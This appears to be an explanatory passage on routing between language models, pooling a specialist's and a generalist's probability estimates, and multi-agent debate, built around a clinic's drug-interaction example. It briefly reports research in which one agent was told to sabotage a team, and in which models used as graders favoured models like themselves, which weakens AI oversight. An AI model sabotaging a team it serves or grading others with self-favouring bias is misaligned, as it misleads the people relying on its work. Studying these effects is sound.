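Each new router tends to do well in its own paper, where its developers choose the rivals and the models. Two larger comparisons from 2026 put many routers through the same tests. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMRouterBench*, collected answers from 33 models on 21 datasets. In one part of the benchmark, five routers chose between 20 small models of similar size. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) lists the average scores:

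| Way of choosing | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| At random | 48.8% |
| Weakest of the five routers | 61.3% |
| Always the best single model | 68.0% |
| Best of the five routers | 71.9% |
| Best model for each dataset, known afterwards | 73.1% |
| A right model for each question, known afterwards | 91.6% |

Four of the five routers beat the best single model, by 2.3 to 3.9 points. The best router, Avengers, groups similar questions and looks up which models did well on each group, without training a neural network. It achieved about three quarters of the improvement possible from knowing which dataset each question came from. Li and colleagues suggest that much of what routers learn is how to make similarly coarse distinctions, such as telling mathematics from programming.

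The other part of the benchmark used 13 leading models of the time, of which GPT-5 was the most accurate. The best routers either beat GPT-5's average accuracy by up to 4% or matched it at up to 31.7% lower cost. Several routers did neither, and FrugalGPT had trouble saving money without losing accuracy. OpenRouter, a commercial service, scored 24.7% below GPT-5, which may be partly because it chose from its own pool of models. The strongest method was Avengers-Pro, which several of the benchmark's researchers had also built.

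*The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 routers on five benchmarks and found that the best ones were almost equally accurate. The top method averaged 77.01% accuracy, and plain kNN averaged 76.95%. Two good routers could choose different models on as many as 70% of questions, yet their accuracy typically differed by about half a percentage point, because the questions that only one of them got right were split about evenly between the two.

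More training data didn't change this much. Lu and colleagues increased the training set from about 23,000 questions to 302,000, used a larger network to read the questions and trained it specifically for routing. Eight learned routers improved by 1.24 points on average, to 69.38%. kNN also reached 69.38% with the same data and the larger network, but no training of its own. *LLM Router* (2026) similarly reports no improvement distinguishable from noise for several more elaborate designs that read only the question.

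In Lu and colleagues' tests, all these routers score 10.6 to 29.4 points below what perfect choices in hindsight would achieve. Part of that gap may be impossible for any router to close. If ten models guessed independently among four options, at least one would be right 94% of the time, but nobody could know beforehand which one to pick. Lu and colleagues checked for this kind of luck by asking each model ten times and counting only what it got right in most attempts. The hindsight score fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%, so luck that varies between attempts explains little of the gap, though a model might still choose the right option for a bad reason every time.

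The running example has the same two ceilings. Routing every question by its true subject gives 871 right answers. Choosing with hindsight whichever system was right would give about 943, if the two systems' mistakes are independent. A clinic should expect to get close to 871, and a simple router may be enough, because its specialist and generalist differ by 12 points in one field and 35 in the others, a much clearer division of labour than among 20 similar general models.

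### The GPT-5 router

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT used a router to choose between a fast model and one that reasons for longer. According to OpenAI's system card, the router based the choice on the type and complexity of the conversation, the need for tools, and requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI said it kept training the router on data about when users switched models, their preferences, and measured correctness.

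Users complained soon after the launch. The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle auto fast and thinking modes* reports that some suspected the router of sending expensive requests to cheaper models. OpenAI let users choose between automatic, fast and thinking modes, and raised the limits on the reasoning model.

OpenAI then withdrew automatic switching in stages. On 11 December 2025, it removed the feature for free users and subscribers to the low-cost Go plan, and their questions then went to the fast model by default, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. In March 2026, it moved the feature into a settings menu for paying users, as OpenAI's note in Devicebase's *Updates to the model picker in ChatGPT* (2026) shows. Leviim's *ChatGPT Models Explained* reports that automatic switching ended for Plus and Pro subscribers on 14 September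 2026. Users now choose a level themselves from ChatGPT's menu, from Instant up to Pro, according to OpenAI, while free users can select Think for harder questions.

People have accused OpenAI of saving money both by using the router and by removing it. Either could be true, because a router saves money if users would otherwise choose the expensive model and costs money if they would otherwise stay with the cheap one. These changes don't show how often the router chose well. The router also chose how long the model should reason, which is a different problem from recognising when a question falls within a specialist's field.

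The Decoder's *Hugging Face launches Omni Chat, an AI router for open source models* describes a public chat service, HuggingChat Omni, that also routes requests by subject. A small model classifies each request by topic and requested action, and the service chooses from more than 100 open models.

### Fugu

Fugu, from the Japanese company Sakana AI, is a language model trained to decide which of a pool of other companies' models to call and what each should do. It looks like a single model to its users. Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu multi-agent system as a model* traces it to two research papers from 2026. One, TRINITY, used an evolutionary algorithm to train a small coordinator that assigns other models the roles of thinker, worker and verifier. The other, the Conductor, used reinforcement learning to train a model that divides a job and writes instructions for the models that will do it.

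The scores that Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu* gave for the test version show a small advantage for the larger Fugu model and none for the smaller one:

| Test | Best single model | Smaller Fugu | Larger Fugu |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 94.4 | 92.4 | 95.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (short programming problems) | 92.4 | 90.4 | 93.2 |
| SWE-bench Pro (changes to real software) | 53.4 | 51.3 | 54.2 |

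GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so a lead of 0.7 points is one or two questions. The best single model differs between tests, so a customer who had to commit to one model would do slightly worse than that column suggests.

At launch, Sakana AI compared Fugu with newer models using scores those models' makers had reported, rather than running every system under the same conditions. Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, points out that the basic Fugu model trailed Claude Opus 4.8 by ten points on SWE-bench Pro, while Fugu Ultra was slightly ahead. A customer who chose the basic version for that kind of work would have done better by directly using one of the models it routes to.

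Thoughtworks also objects that users can't see which models handled a request, so if an answer gets worse, they can't tell whether the router changed its choice. Thoughtworks helps companies build their own systems, so it has an interest in advising them to own their routing, but a clinic investigating a harmful answer would need a record of which models were used. The Decoder's *Sakana AI's Fugu orchestrates multiple LLMs to match Anthropic's Fable and Mythos* notes that the announcement doesn't give the number of extra tokens Fugu uses by calling several models. Without that figure, readers can't tell whether a single model with the same budget would have matched Fugu.

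### Switchyard

NVIDIA's NeMo Switchyard is free software that chooses a model for each call an application makes, so the model can change in the middle of a task. In Business Standard's example of an agent fixing a bug, a strong model studies the code and makes a plan, a smaller one writes the changes, and the strong model returns only if the tests fail. Routing each call lets the router use failed tests and error messages, which are not available to a router that reads only the original request.

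NVIDIA claims that Switchyard matched the accuracy of leading models while cutting the cost of a task to about a third of what it would be with Claude Opus 4.8 alone. Business Standard stresses that these are the company's internal benchmarks. The saving depends on how often the small model fails. If a call to the small model costs a quarter as much as a call to the strong one, four failed attempts cost as much as one strong call, which must still be paid for.

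### How routers fail

A router has collapsed when it sends nearly every question to one model. In *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026), the smallest model was the correct choice for 79.3% of the test questions, and three versions of a router all scored about 79.3% by choosing it almost every time. Removing the features that described the question made no difference. On MedQA, the set of medical exam questions, the router got 39.2% right, although for about 83% of the questions at least one model in the pool could answer correctly. Counting how often the router picks each model reveals the collapse, just as it reveals a neglected specialist.

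*Breaking the Tie* (2026) attributes collapse to noise in the training labels. Whether a model gets a particular question right is partly chance, and a router trained on single results may learn only which model is best overall. The paper proposes grouping similar questions and training the router on each model's success across the group. This should help a clinic too, because ten questions about blood thinners measure the specialist's ability better than one does.

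Models released after the router is trained cause a different failure. It has no record of them, so it either ignores them or relies on an old version's results. The method in *Breaking the Tie* has to evaluate every new model before the router can use it, and Sakana AI retrains Fugu's coordinators as models come out. This failure shows up as a change in the router's accuracy after a model update, with no change in its choices. With kNN, the clinic can avoid retraining by running the new version on the stored questions and replacing the old results.

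A question's text doesn't always reveal how hard it is. Lu and colleagues found that questions only a few models answered correctly made up 8.5–43% of each benchmark but accounted for 53–81% of the gap between routers and the perfect score. Routers chose almost the same mix of models for these hard questions as for all questions, favouring the best overall model, although correct answers were spread more evenly across models. Li and colleagues found 410 questions that at most three of 20 models got right, and their best router answered only 24.6% of them correctly. A clinic would see this as a run of failures on questions that look routine. Analysing the question more closely may not help, so Lu and colleagues suggest letting a model begin its answer and routing based on that partial answer, which makes the router more like a cascade.

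Sellers can also present a cost saving as if it were quality. Suppose the cheap model gets 70% of questions right at a cost of 1 unit per question, and the strong model gets 80% right at a cost of 20. A vendor advertises a router that keeps 94% of the strong model's accuracy at about half the cost. Tossing a coin to choose the model for each question would do the same, because accuracy would average 75%, which is 94% of 80%, and cost would average 10.5. Either way, the error rate rises from 20% to 25%. A buyer should ask for the router's actual accuracy and for the accuracy of a random mix that costs the same.

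### Testing the clinic's router

The clinic compares using the router with sending every question to the generalist. Questions that the router keeps with the generalist get the same answer either way, so only those it refers to the specialist can change the result. If the router misplaces 10% of each group, the clinic has to run both systems on only 270 drug questions and 70 others, instead of all 1,000.

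Even so, those 340 questions may be too few to confirm the expected gain of 8. If the two systems' mistakes are independent, the specialist will be right and the generalist wrong on about 55 of the questions, and the reverse will happen on about 47. The difference is 8, with a margin of error of about 20. The clinic would need more than 6,000 questions to distinguish a gain of this size from none.

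The clinic can learn more from the same 1,000 questions if a pharmacist marks which ones are about drug interactions and the clinic then counts the router's two kinds of mistake. Multiplying the counts by 0.12 and 0.35 gives an estimate of the gain with a margin of about 6, provided that the clinic already knows each system's accuracy on each group of questions. The estimate also assumes that misplaced questions are neither harder nor easier than the rest. This may not hold for wrong referrals, because a question that mentions two drugs but is about something else could be easier for the drug specialist than a question about a rash.

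The clinic should run the same count on the crude rule of referring any question that names two drugs. Once the router is in use, the clinic should record every choice it makes and the versions of both systems. It should also track the share of questions referred, which would be about 34% here. If that share drifts, either patients are asking different questions or the router has changed, and the clinic should repeat the count.

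## Resolving disagreement between a specialist and a generalist

A cascade or a discussion can leave the clinic with two conflicting answers. Suppose the patient asks whether her new antibiotic is dangerous with her blood thinner. The generalist estimates a 30% chance of a dangerous interaction, and the specialist estimates 90%. The clinic could use the specialist's figure, combine the two figures (pooling), or look for more evidence, and the right choice depends on why the estimates differ.

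### What it means to treat a system as an expert

Philosophers who study deference often start from a simple rule. You treat someone as an expert if, on learning that their probability for a claim is $x$, you make $x$ your own probability. Write $P(A)$ for the expert's probability that $A$ is true and $\pi$ for yours:

$$\pi\bigl(A \mid P(A) = x\bigr) = x$$

This rule is known as Reflection. A generalist that followed it would move from 30% to 90% on learning the specialist's figure.

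Hall (2004), in *Two mistakes about credence and chance*, distinguished two reasons for treating someone as an expert. A "database expert" has more information than you. An "analyst expert" is better at working out what a given body of evidence supports, but may lack facts that you have. With an analyst, you should ask what probability she would give if she also had your evidence $E$, and adopt that:

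$$\pi\bigl(A \mid E \text{ and } P(A \mid E) = x\bigr) = x$$

Suppose the generalist has read in the patient's notes that the antibiotic is a cream, which usually puts much less of the drug into the blood than a tablet does. The specialist received only the two drug names, so its figure of 90% doesn't account for the cream. The generalist should pass that fact to the specialist and adopt whatever figure it returns.

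Reflection also fails for what philosophers call a modest expert, one that isn't certain its own opinions are the expert ones. If you learn exactly which opinions are the expert's, you become certain of something a modest expert is uncertain about, so you can't have adopted all of its opinions. A popular repair, New Reflection, is to adopt the opinions the expert would have if it learned the same fact.

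*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) shows that this repair, New Reflection, is too weak. In its example, either $a$ or $b$ is true, and the expert always gives the true one a probability of only 20%. You would do better to keep your own 50%. But you still satisfy New Reflection, because the expert would become certain of the truth if it learned which opinions were its own.

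They propose instead that you defer to an expert when you would rather base every decision on its opinions than on your own. They prove that this is equivalent to expecting its estimates to be more accurate than yours on every reasonable measure of accuracy. Deference can also be limited to certain questions. For example, you might let a weather forecaster decide whether you take an umbrella, but not whether you throw out last week's bananas.

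Deference limited in this way doesn't always require copying the expert's number. In an invented example, a specialist gives half of all drug pairs a 70% chance of interacting dangerously and the other half a 30% chance. In the clinic's records, 90% of the first group and 10% of the second interact dangerously. A generalist that knew nothing else would give every pair 50%, and the clinic would never do worse on average by using the specialist's figures instead. But the best response to a figure of 70% is to believe 90%, because this specialist is underconfident.

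The test that Dorst and colleagues propose is useful to a clinic because the clinic can apply it to past cases. If decisions based on the specialist's figures would have turned out better overall than decisions based on the generalist's, no matter how serious each kind of error is, the clinic has good reason to defer to the specialist on questions of that kind.

### Replacing a judgment or adding to it

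Someone who accepts an expert's authority still has to decide what to do with their own reasons. Linda Zagzebski argued for a "preemption thesis" in a 2012 book. As Jäger summarises it in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), a person who realises that an authority believes something should adopt the belief and replace all her earlier reasons with the fact that the authority believes it. The opposing view is that she should treat the authority's belief as strong evidence and weigh it with everything else she knows.

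The running example shows what each side has in its favour. Suppose all 300 drug questions ask only whether two drugs interact dangerously, so the answer is yes or no. If the generalist (80% right) and the specialist (92% right) make independent mistakes, the expected results are:

| | Specialist right | Specialist wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Generalist right | 221 | 19 |
| Generalist wrong | 55 | 5 |

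The specialist and the generalist disagree on 74 questions, and the specialist is right on 55 of them. If the generalist kept its own answer in a random half of these disagreements, the clinic would gain about 10 right answers and lose about 28. This is the practical case for preemption, since someone who weighs an expert's advice against their own opinion will sometimes overrule the expert, and will usually be wrong to do so.

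But preemption also loses the 19 questions that only the generalist gets right. If most of those involve creams, a clinic that notices the pattern can defer to the generalist on creams and recover many of them without losing the 55.

Preemption also discards the evidence that agreement provides. The two systems give the same answer on 226 questions, and that answer is right on 221 of them, or 98%. A generalist that discarded its own reasons would have only the specialist's 92% record to go on. Jäger similarly argues that the preemption thesis is especially problematic when the person and the authority already agree. He proposes that authorities should also help people understand how their own reasons bear on the question.

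The philosophical debate continues, and *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025) examines what duties people would still have towards experts if they rejected preemption. For two AI systems, the question is partly empirical, because a record of past answers can show whether the generalist's answer helps to predict the truth once the clinic knows the specialist's.

### Four ways to combine 30% and 90%

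If both figures are informative, the clinic needs a formula for combining them. Common formulas give quite different results, and each is correct under a different assumption about where the figures came from.

| Rule | Result | When it is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Full deference | 90% | The specialist is calibrated, and the generalist's figure adds nothing to it |
| Average the probabilities | 60% | One of the two is the right system to follow, with an even chance of being either |
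| Average the log-odds | 66% | Both read the same evidence, and each misreads it by an independent random amount |
| Combine independent evidence | 79% | Both started at 50% and then used separate evidence |

A clinic can average the specialist's probability of 90% and the generalist's 30% when it can't tell whether a question belongs to the specialist's field. If there is an even chance that it does, the average is $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 60\%$. If the clinic is 75% sure that it should follow the specialist, the weighted average is $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.3 = 75\%$.

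The other two rules use odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 30% is odds of 3 to 7, and 90% is odds of 9 to 1. The logarithm of the odds is zero at 50% and grows without limit as a probability approaches 100%. The average here is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\ln\tfrac{0.3}{0.7} + \ln\tfrac{0.9}{0.1}\right) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}(-0.85 + 2.20) \approx 0.67$$

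which converts back to 66%. If both systems have seen the same facts and each makes a random error in judging how strongly they point one way, averaging cancels some of the error. It gives the best estimate of the log-odds that the evidence supports, provided that neither system tends to make larger errors and the clinic has no prior view of how strong the evidence is.

Extreme figures influence this average much more. If the generalist had given 0.1% instead of 30%, averaging the probabilities would give 45%, but averaging the log-odds would give 9%. An overconfident system can therefore dominate the result, so the clinic should correct each system's calibration before averaging.

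When the two systems use separate evidence, their odds can be multiplied. Here $\frac{3}{7} \times \frac{9}{1} = \frac{27}{7}$, a probability of 79%. This method would suit a case where the generalist had read only the patient's notes and the specialist had used only laboratory data on the two drugs.

That calculation assumes that both systems started at 50%. If both started from some other odds $o_0$, the rule for final odds $o_G$ and $o_S$ is

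$$\text{pooled odds} = \frac{o_G \times o_S}{o_0}$$

Suppose that only 10% of the drug pairs patients ask about are dangerous, and that both systems knew this. The starting odds are then 1 to 9, and the pooled probability is 97%. This is higher than either system's figure because the generalist's evidence also pointed towards danger, raising its estimate from 10% to 30%. A clinic that averaged the two figures would treat that evidence as reassuring.

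### Why shared errors matter

Multiplying the odds counts the same evidence twice if both systems learned from the same mistaken article. Voting has the same weakness. If three systems are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, the majority is right with probability

$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.896$$

If they always make identical mistakes, the majority is right only 80% of the time, so the second and third systems add nothing.

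The result can also fall outside that range. If no two of the systems are ever wrong on the same question, the majority is always right. If exactly two systems are wrong whenever any is, the majority is right only 70% of the time, which is worse than a single system.

Voting is especially risky when one voter is a specialist. Suppose the clinic lets the specialist and two generalists vote on a yes-or-no drug question. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 93% of the time, compared with 92% for the specialist alone. But if the two generalists always give the same answer, they outvote the specialist whenever it disagrees, and accuracy falls to the generalists' 80%.

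Adding more voters doesn't remove shared errors. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives the lowest error rate that a majority vote can reach on yes-or-no questions, however many models take part. In its model, each voter's answer depends on a normally distributed quantity, partly common to all voters and partly its own. If every voter has accuracy $\alpha$ and these quantities have correlation $\rho$, the floor is

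$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. With an accuracy of 80% and a correlation of 0.5, the floor is about 11.7%. An unlimited number of these voters would be right 88.3% of the time, slightly less often than three independent ones.

### How alike language models' errors are

Measurements suggest that language models' errors are far from independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used answers from two public leaderboards to count how often two models chose the same wrong option when both got a question wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Among 349 models on the other, the figures were 42% and 13%.

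Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both missed, although neither company had announced a direct connection between the models.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend using a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two models that are each 90% accurate will both be right on 81% of questions by luck and both be wrong on another 1%, so agreement has to exceed 82% before it suggests anything in common. Their measure takes the agreement beyond what luck would produce and divides it by the most there could be:

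$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

On yes-or-no questions, if the two models agreed 91% of the time, $\kappa$ would be 0.09/0.18 = 0.5. The full version also uses the probabilities each model assigns to every option. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, and that models used as graders gave higher scores to models resembling themselves, even after allowing for accuracy. A clinic therefore can't safely ask a third general model to settle a disagreement, because it may favour the generalist for making mistakes similar to its own.

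More recent studies agree that shared errors are common but vary in how strong they find them:

- For 15 models available in 2026, Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured an average correlation of 0.38 to 0.46 between pairs, depending on the questions.
- *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had models judge which of two replies was better. Errors had a correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies, but only 0.07 between leading models and open ones.
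- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.
- *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models for rough numerical estimates. Errors had a correlation of 0.59 between different models, so an average of 30 estimates was worth about 1.65 independent ones.

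*Agreement Overstates Evidence* cautions that the most independent group of judges doesn't always vote most accurately, since it may include weaker judges. So the very low correlation between leading and open judges doesn't by itself show that mixing them would improve accuracy.

Chen, of the company KAIKAKU, adds that an average correlation can hide the questions every model gets wrong. No router, cascade or vote can succeed on those questions, because none of the available answers is right. He tested 67 models on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. Of the 330 problems for which he had every model's answer, all the models failed the same 17, or 5.2%. This was more than twice the number predicted from the correlations, though 17 problems are too few to measure the difference precisely.

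A simple model shows what such correlations would mean for the clinic. Suppose each system's leaning towards the right answer follows a bell curve, and the system is right when the leaning is above zero. An accuracy of 92% puts the specialist's average leaning at $d_S = 1.41$ standard deviations above zero, and an accuracy of 80% puts the generalist's at $d_G = 0.84$. If the leanings have correlation $r$, the best possible way of combining them has accuracy

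$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{d_S^2 + d_G^2 - 2r\,d_S d_G}{1-r^2}}\right)$$

| Correlation $r$ | Accuracy of the best combination |
|---|---|
| 0 | 94.9% |
| 0.2 | 93.5% |
| 0.4 | 92.5% |
| 0.6 | 92.0% |

If the specialist's and generalist's errors were independent, pooling their answers would get about nine more of the 300 drug questions right than using the specialist alone. With a correlation of 0.4, pooling would gain one or two. At 0.6, the best policy is to ignore the generalist. These correlations are between the systems' underlying leanings, and are higher than those between lists of right and wrong answers. In Chen's mathematics test, the average correlation was 0.53 for right and wrong answers and 0.78 for underlying leanings.

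None of these studies measured a specialist paired with a generalist. A medical model made by fine-tuning a general one probably shares many of that model's errors. A program that looks up drug pairs in a database should share fewer, so its agreement with the generalist would be stronger evidence that the answer is correct.

### What happens when the systems discuss it

The clinic could let the two systems discuss their disagreement instead of applying a formula. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) tested whether teams of language models make good use of a member with more expertise.

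Each team had four agents. They answered alone, shared their answers, discussed them for four rounds in random order, and then each gave a final answer. The team's answer was the majority vote. The researchers compared teams in which nobody knew who the expert was, teams told who the expert was, and the expert working alone.

Three tasks came from research on human groups. In NASA Moon Survival and Lost at Sea, a team ranks 15 items by their usefulness after a crash landing on the moon or a yacht fire. In Student Body President, it ranks four candidates, and the shared information points to the wrong winner unless members also reveal what only they know. The researchers created an expert by giving one agent the relevant information. The score is the total number of places by which items are out of position, so lower is better:

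| Task | Expert alone | Team with one expert, whom it knows | Team of four experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA Moon Survival | 15.0 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
| Lost at Sea | 21.4 | 30.6 | 19.1 |
| Student Body President | 2.6 | 4.6 | 1.8 |

The last column comes from a smaller check in which all four agents had the expert's information. Those teams did about as well as one expert, so discussion itself doesn't seem to make the answer worse. The loss appears when three agents without that information join the expert.

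Telling the team who the expert was made little difference on the survival tasks, though it reduced the team's error on Student Body President from 6.1 to 4.6. The instructions already told agents to adopt the expert's whole ranking and change it only for a clear reason. For NASA Moon Survival, the researchers also used software to search for better wording. The resulting instruction to "copy the expert exactly" reduced the team's error from 23.2 to 16.8, while the expert alone had an error of 13.6.

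The team also divided the information among all four agents and compared their result with that of one agent that had all of it. In the election task, identifying which agent knew what reduced the extra error from 66% to 17%. On NASA Moon Survival, the extra error stayed above 100%.

Transcripts suggest that the agents compromised. In one, the expert explained that a heating unit should stay low in the ranking because the crew would be on the light side of the moon and their suits controlled temperature. Another agent called these points valid but still proposed moving the unit up to eighth place. On NASA Moon Survival and Student Body President, teams fell further short of the expert when their members proposed more compromises or the expert gave way more often. Teams whose other members deferred more often did better. On Lost at Sea, none of these links was statistically significant. The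 findings for all three tasks are only correlations, from about 30 conversations per task.

On all three tasks, teams did worse relative to the expert as they grew from two to four to eight agents. Part of the effect could be arithmetic. Only one agent had the expert's information and every agent had an equal vote, so the uninformed share of the votes rose from half to seven eighths.

A team's reluctance to follow any one member may protect it from a bad one. In another test, Pappu and colleagues gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team, but the team's results hardly changed. They suggest that the same habit of compromise reduces the influence of experts and saboteurs alike. However, they ran each version only three times, no team had an expert, and the result might be explained simply by the other agents outvoting the saboteur.

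All of these ranking tasks used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, two small models that were old by 2026, so the results are weak evidence about how current models would treat a specialist.

### Reading the benchmark results

Pappu and colleagues also tested more capable models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 100 questions from each of five benchmarks. In these tests, no agent received special information. Each team combined four different models, and the "expert" changed from question to question.

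| Benchmark | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | Best single model | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 86.0% | 86.0% | 86.5% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 76.0% | 83.0% | 78.0% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 51.0% | 60.0% | 52.0% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions) | 28.0% | 36.0% | 29.0% | 47.5% |
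| MATH-500 | 63.0% | 75.0% | 73.5% | 79.0% |

The paper's main reported result is that teams fall 6.3% to 41.1% short of their best member, and it concludes that this happens even when they know who the expert is. But these figures are for teams that did not know, and they measure the shortfall from the last column, which is the score an ideal judge would get by picking a correct member whenever there was one. No single model reaches that score. Calculated the same way, teams that did know who the expert was fell 3.7% to 24.2% short.

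Those informed teams beat the best single model on four of the five benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, they got 36% right and GPT-5 alone got 29%. This isn't a fair comparison either, because the researchers chose the expert for each question after checking which models had answered it correctly. One version of the instructions, for short factual questions, told agents that the expert's first answer was known to be correct, which is information a clinic never has. With 100 questions per benchmark, each score also has a margin of error of roughly 7 to 10 points.

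A clinic's choice is closer to one between the best single model and the team that doesn't know which member is its expert. The team scored about the same as the single model on four benchmarks and ten points lower on MATH-500. It needed at least 24 replies per question, counting the answers before and after discussion, while a single model needs one. If the clinic already knows which system is best for a type of question, these results give it little reason to have the systems discuss it.

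### Debate and voting

In a debate, each system answers, sees the others' answers and revises its own before a final vote. Pappu and colleagues compared this with a vote in which nobody saw anyone else's answer. In both cases, nobody named an expert:

| Benchmark | Vote only | Debate, then vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 83% | 87% | 86.5% |
| GPQA Diamond | 73% | 80% | 78% |
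| SimpleQA | 44% | 48% | 52% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 14% | 26% | 29% |
| MATH-500 | 61% | 70% | 73.5% |

Debate beat voting on every benchmark, by seven points on average. This seems to conflict with a 2025 study by Choi, Zhu and Li, who found, according to Pappu and colleagues, that voting alone produces nearly all the benefit of debating and then voting.

The make-up of the teams may explain the difference. Pappu and colleagues chose models that varied widely in ability. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5 got 29% right and the other three got between 12.5% and 15%, so in a plain vote GPT-5 was often outvoted when it was right. Debate gave the weaker models a chance to switch to its answer. Many other experiments use copies of one model, so no member is consistently stronger and switching helps less.

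Voting did worse than the best single model on all five benchmarks, while debate roughly matched it. So when models differ in ability, debate may recover much of the performance lost by voting, but neither method clearly improves on asking the strongest model alone.

The clinic has only two systems, so a vote can't settle a disagreement between them on a yes-or-no question. The result of a debate depends on which system concedes, and the transcripts suggest that an expert who concedes too easily can make the answer worse. The clinic should therefore record both systems' answers before either sees the other's. Otherwise, they might agree only because one persuaded the other.

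Discussion can still help by passing on facts. If the generalist reports that the antibiotic is a cream, the specialist may correctly lower its estimate. If the generalist reports only its own estimate of 30%, the specialist can't determine whether that number is based on something in the notes or is a mistake.

### Choosing between deferring, pooling and more evidence

When the systems disagree, the clinic should first check whether the disagreement changes what it will do. Suppose that missing a dangerous interaction costs 100 and a false alarm costs 20, as in an earlier example. Warning the patient is the cheaper choice when

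$$100p > 20(1-p)$$

which is true for any probability above about 17%. Both 30% and 90% are above that, so the clinic should warn her whichever system is right.

If both kinds of error cost 100 and asking the pharmacist costs 20, the choice of rule does affect whether the clinic should ask her. By Chow's rule, it should ask whenever the probability is between 20% and 80%. The clinic would therefore ask her if it averaged the probabilities (60%), averaged the log-odds (66%) or combined the evidence as independent (79%), but would act without her under full deference (90%).

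If the disagreement still matters, the clinic should check that both systems are answering the same question from the same facts. It should give each system the details that only the other had, then ask again. This may resolve the disagreement without any formula, and it takes only one more reply from each system.

If the systems still disagree, the clinic needs a record of which one was right in earlier disagreements of the same kind. Each system's overall accuracy isn't enough, because it doesn't show how much their errors overlap. In the running example, the specialist would be right in 55 of 74 disagreements (74%, with a margin of error of about 10 points), so it is usually the better one to follow.

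Always deferring to the specialist is the sensible default when it is usually right in disagreements and the clinic can't predict the exceptions. If the exceptions have something in common, such as being about creams, the clinic can treat those questions separately and defer on everything else.

Pooling is worth trying when both systems give informative probabilities and the clinic has several hundred past questions with known answers. It can then let the data choose the weights. Write $\ell_G$ and $\ell_S$ for the two systems' log-odds and fit

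$$\text{pooled log-odds} = a + b_G\,\ell_G + b_S\,\ell_S$$

Full deference is the case where $a$ and $b_G$ are 0 and $b_S$ is 1. Averaging the log-odds sets both weights to one half, and combining independent evidence sets both to 1. The fitted weights also correct for overconfidence and shared errors. If the formula doesn't beat full deference on questions the clinic held out of the fitting, full deference is the simpler choice, and the clinic can stop running the generalist on such questions.

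The clinic should look for more evidence when it has no useful record, or when the expected harm of acting on the pooled figure outweighs the burden of finding out more. The best source is one likely to fail for different reasons, such as a database of known interactions, the pharmacist or the patient. Another general model is usually a poor choice, even if it comes from a different company.

A new clinic will have no record, so it could begin by deferring to the specialist on drug interactions and sending the pharmacist a random sample of the disagreements. Her answers would give the clinic the record it needs to choose a better rule.

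## Coordinating several specialised agents on one job

To review a patient's medicines before her operation, the clinic could use one general agent or have an orchestrator divide the job among several specialised ones. Dividing it adds the work of choosing the agents, briefing them and combining their results, so the clinic should first ask whether to divide it at all.

### The case for narrower agents

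One reason to divide a job among agents is that each may work better with fewer options. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) introduced General AgentBench, which draws on seven existing benchmarks for search, coding, reasoning and tool use. The study compared ten models in two settings. In the domain-specific setting, a model had only the tools that suited the type of task. In the general setting, it had the tools for every domain and was not told the type of task.

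Average scores typically fell by 10–30% in the general setting. The drop was 7.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 31.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These percentages are relative to the original score, so GPT-5's fall from 60.9 to 47.1 is a 22.7% drop. Some search scores rose because tools meant for another domain helped. In one case, an agent looking for a particular AI model queried a model database directly, while its counterpart with only web search spent six turns refining its queries and found less.

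These results support giving each agent a short list of relevant tools, but they don't show that a team of agents would do better, because Li and colleagues tested single agents in both settings. A clinic might get much of the benefit by having a router load the right tools into one agent, without any handovers.

### When a team does better than one agent

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team. They ran 260 combinations of model, benchmark and team structure, keeping the tools, instructions and maximum total number of reasoning rounds the same. In one kind of team, the agents worked independently and a program joined their outputs. In another, an orchestrator assigned and reviewed the work. In the other two, the agents talked directly to each other, either with or without an orchestrator.

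| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent agents | Orchestrated team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | about 55% | 63.1% |
| Web research | 31.8% | about 21% | about 32% |
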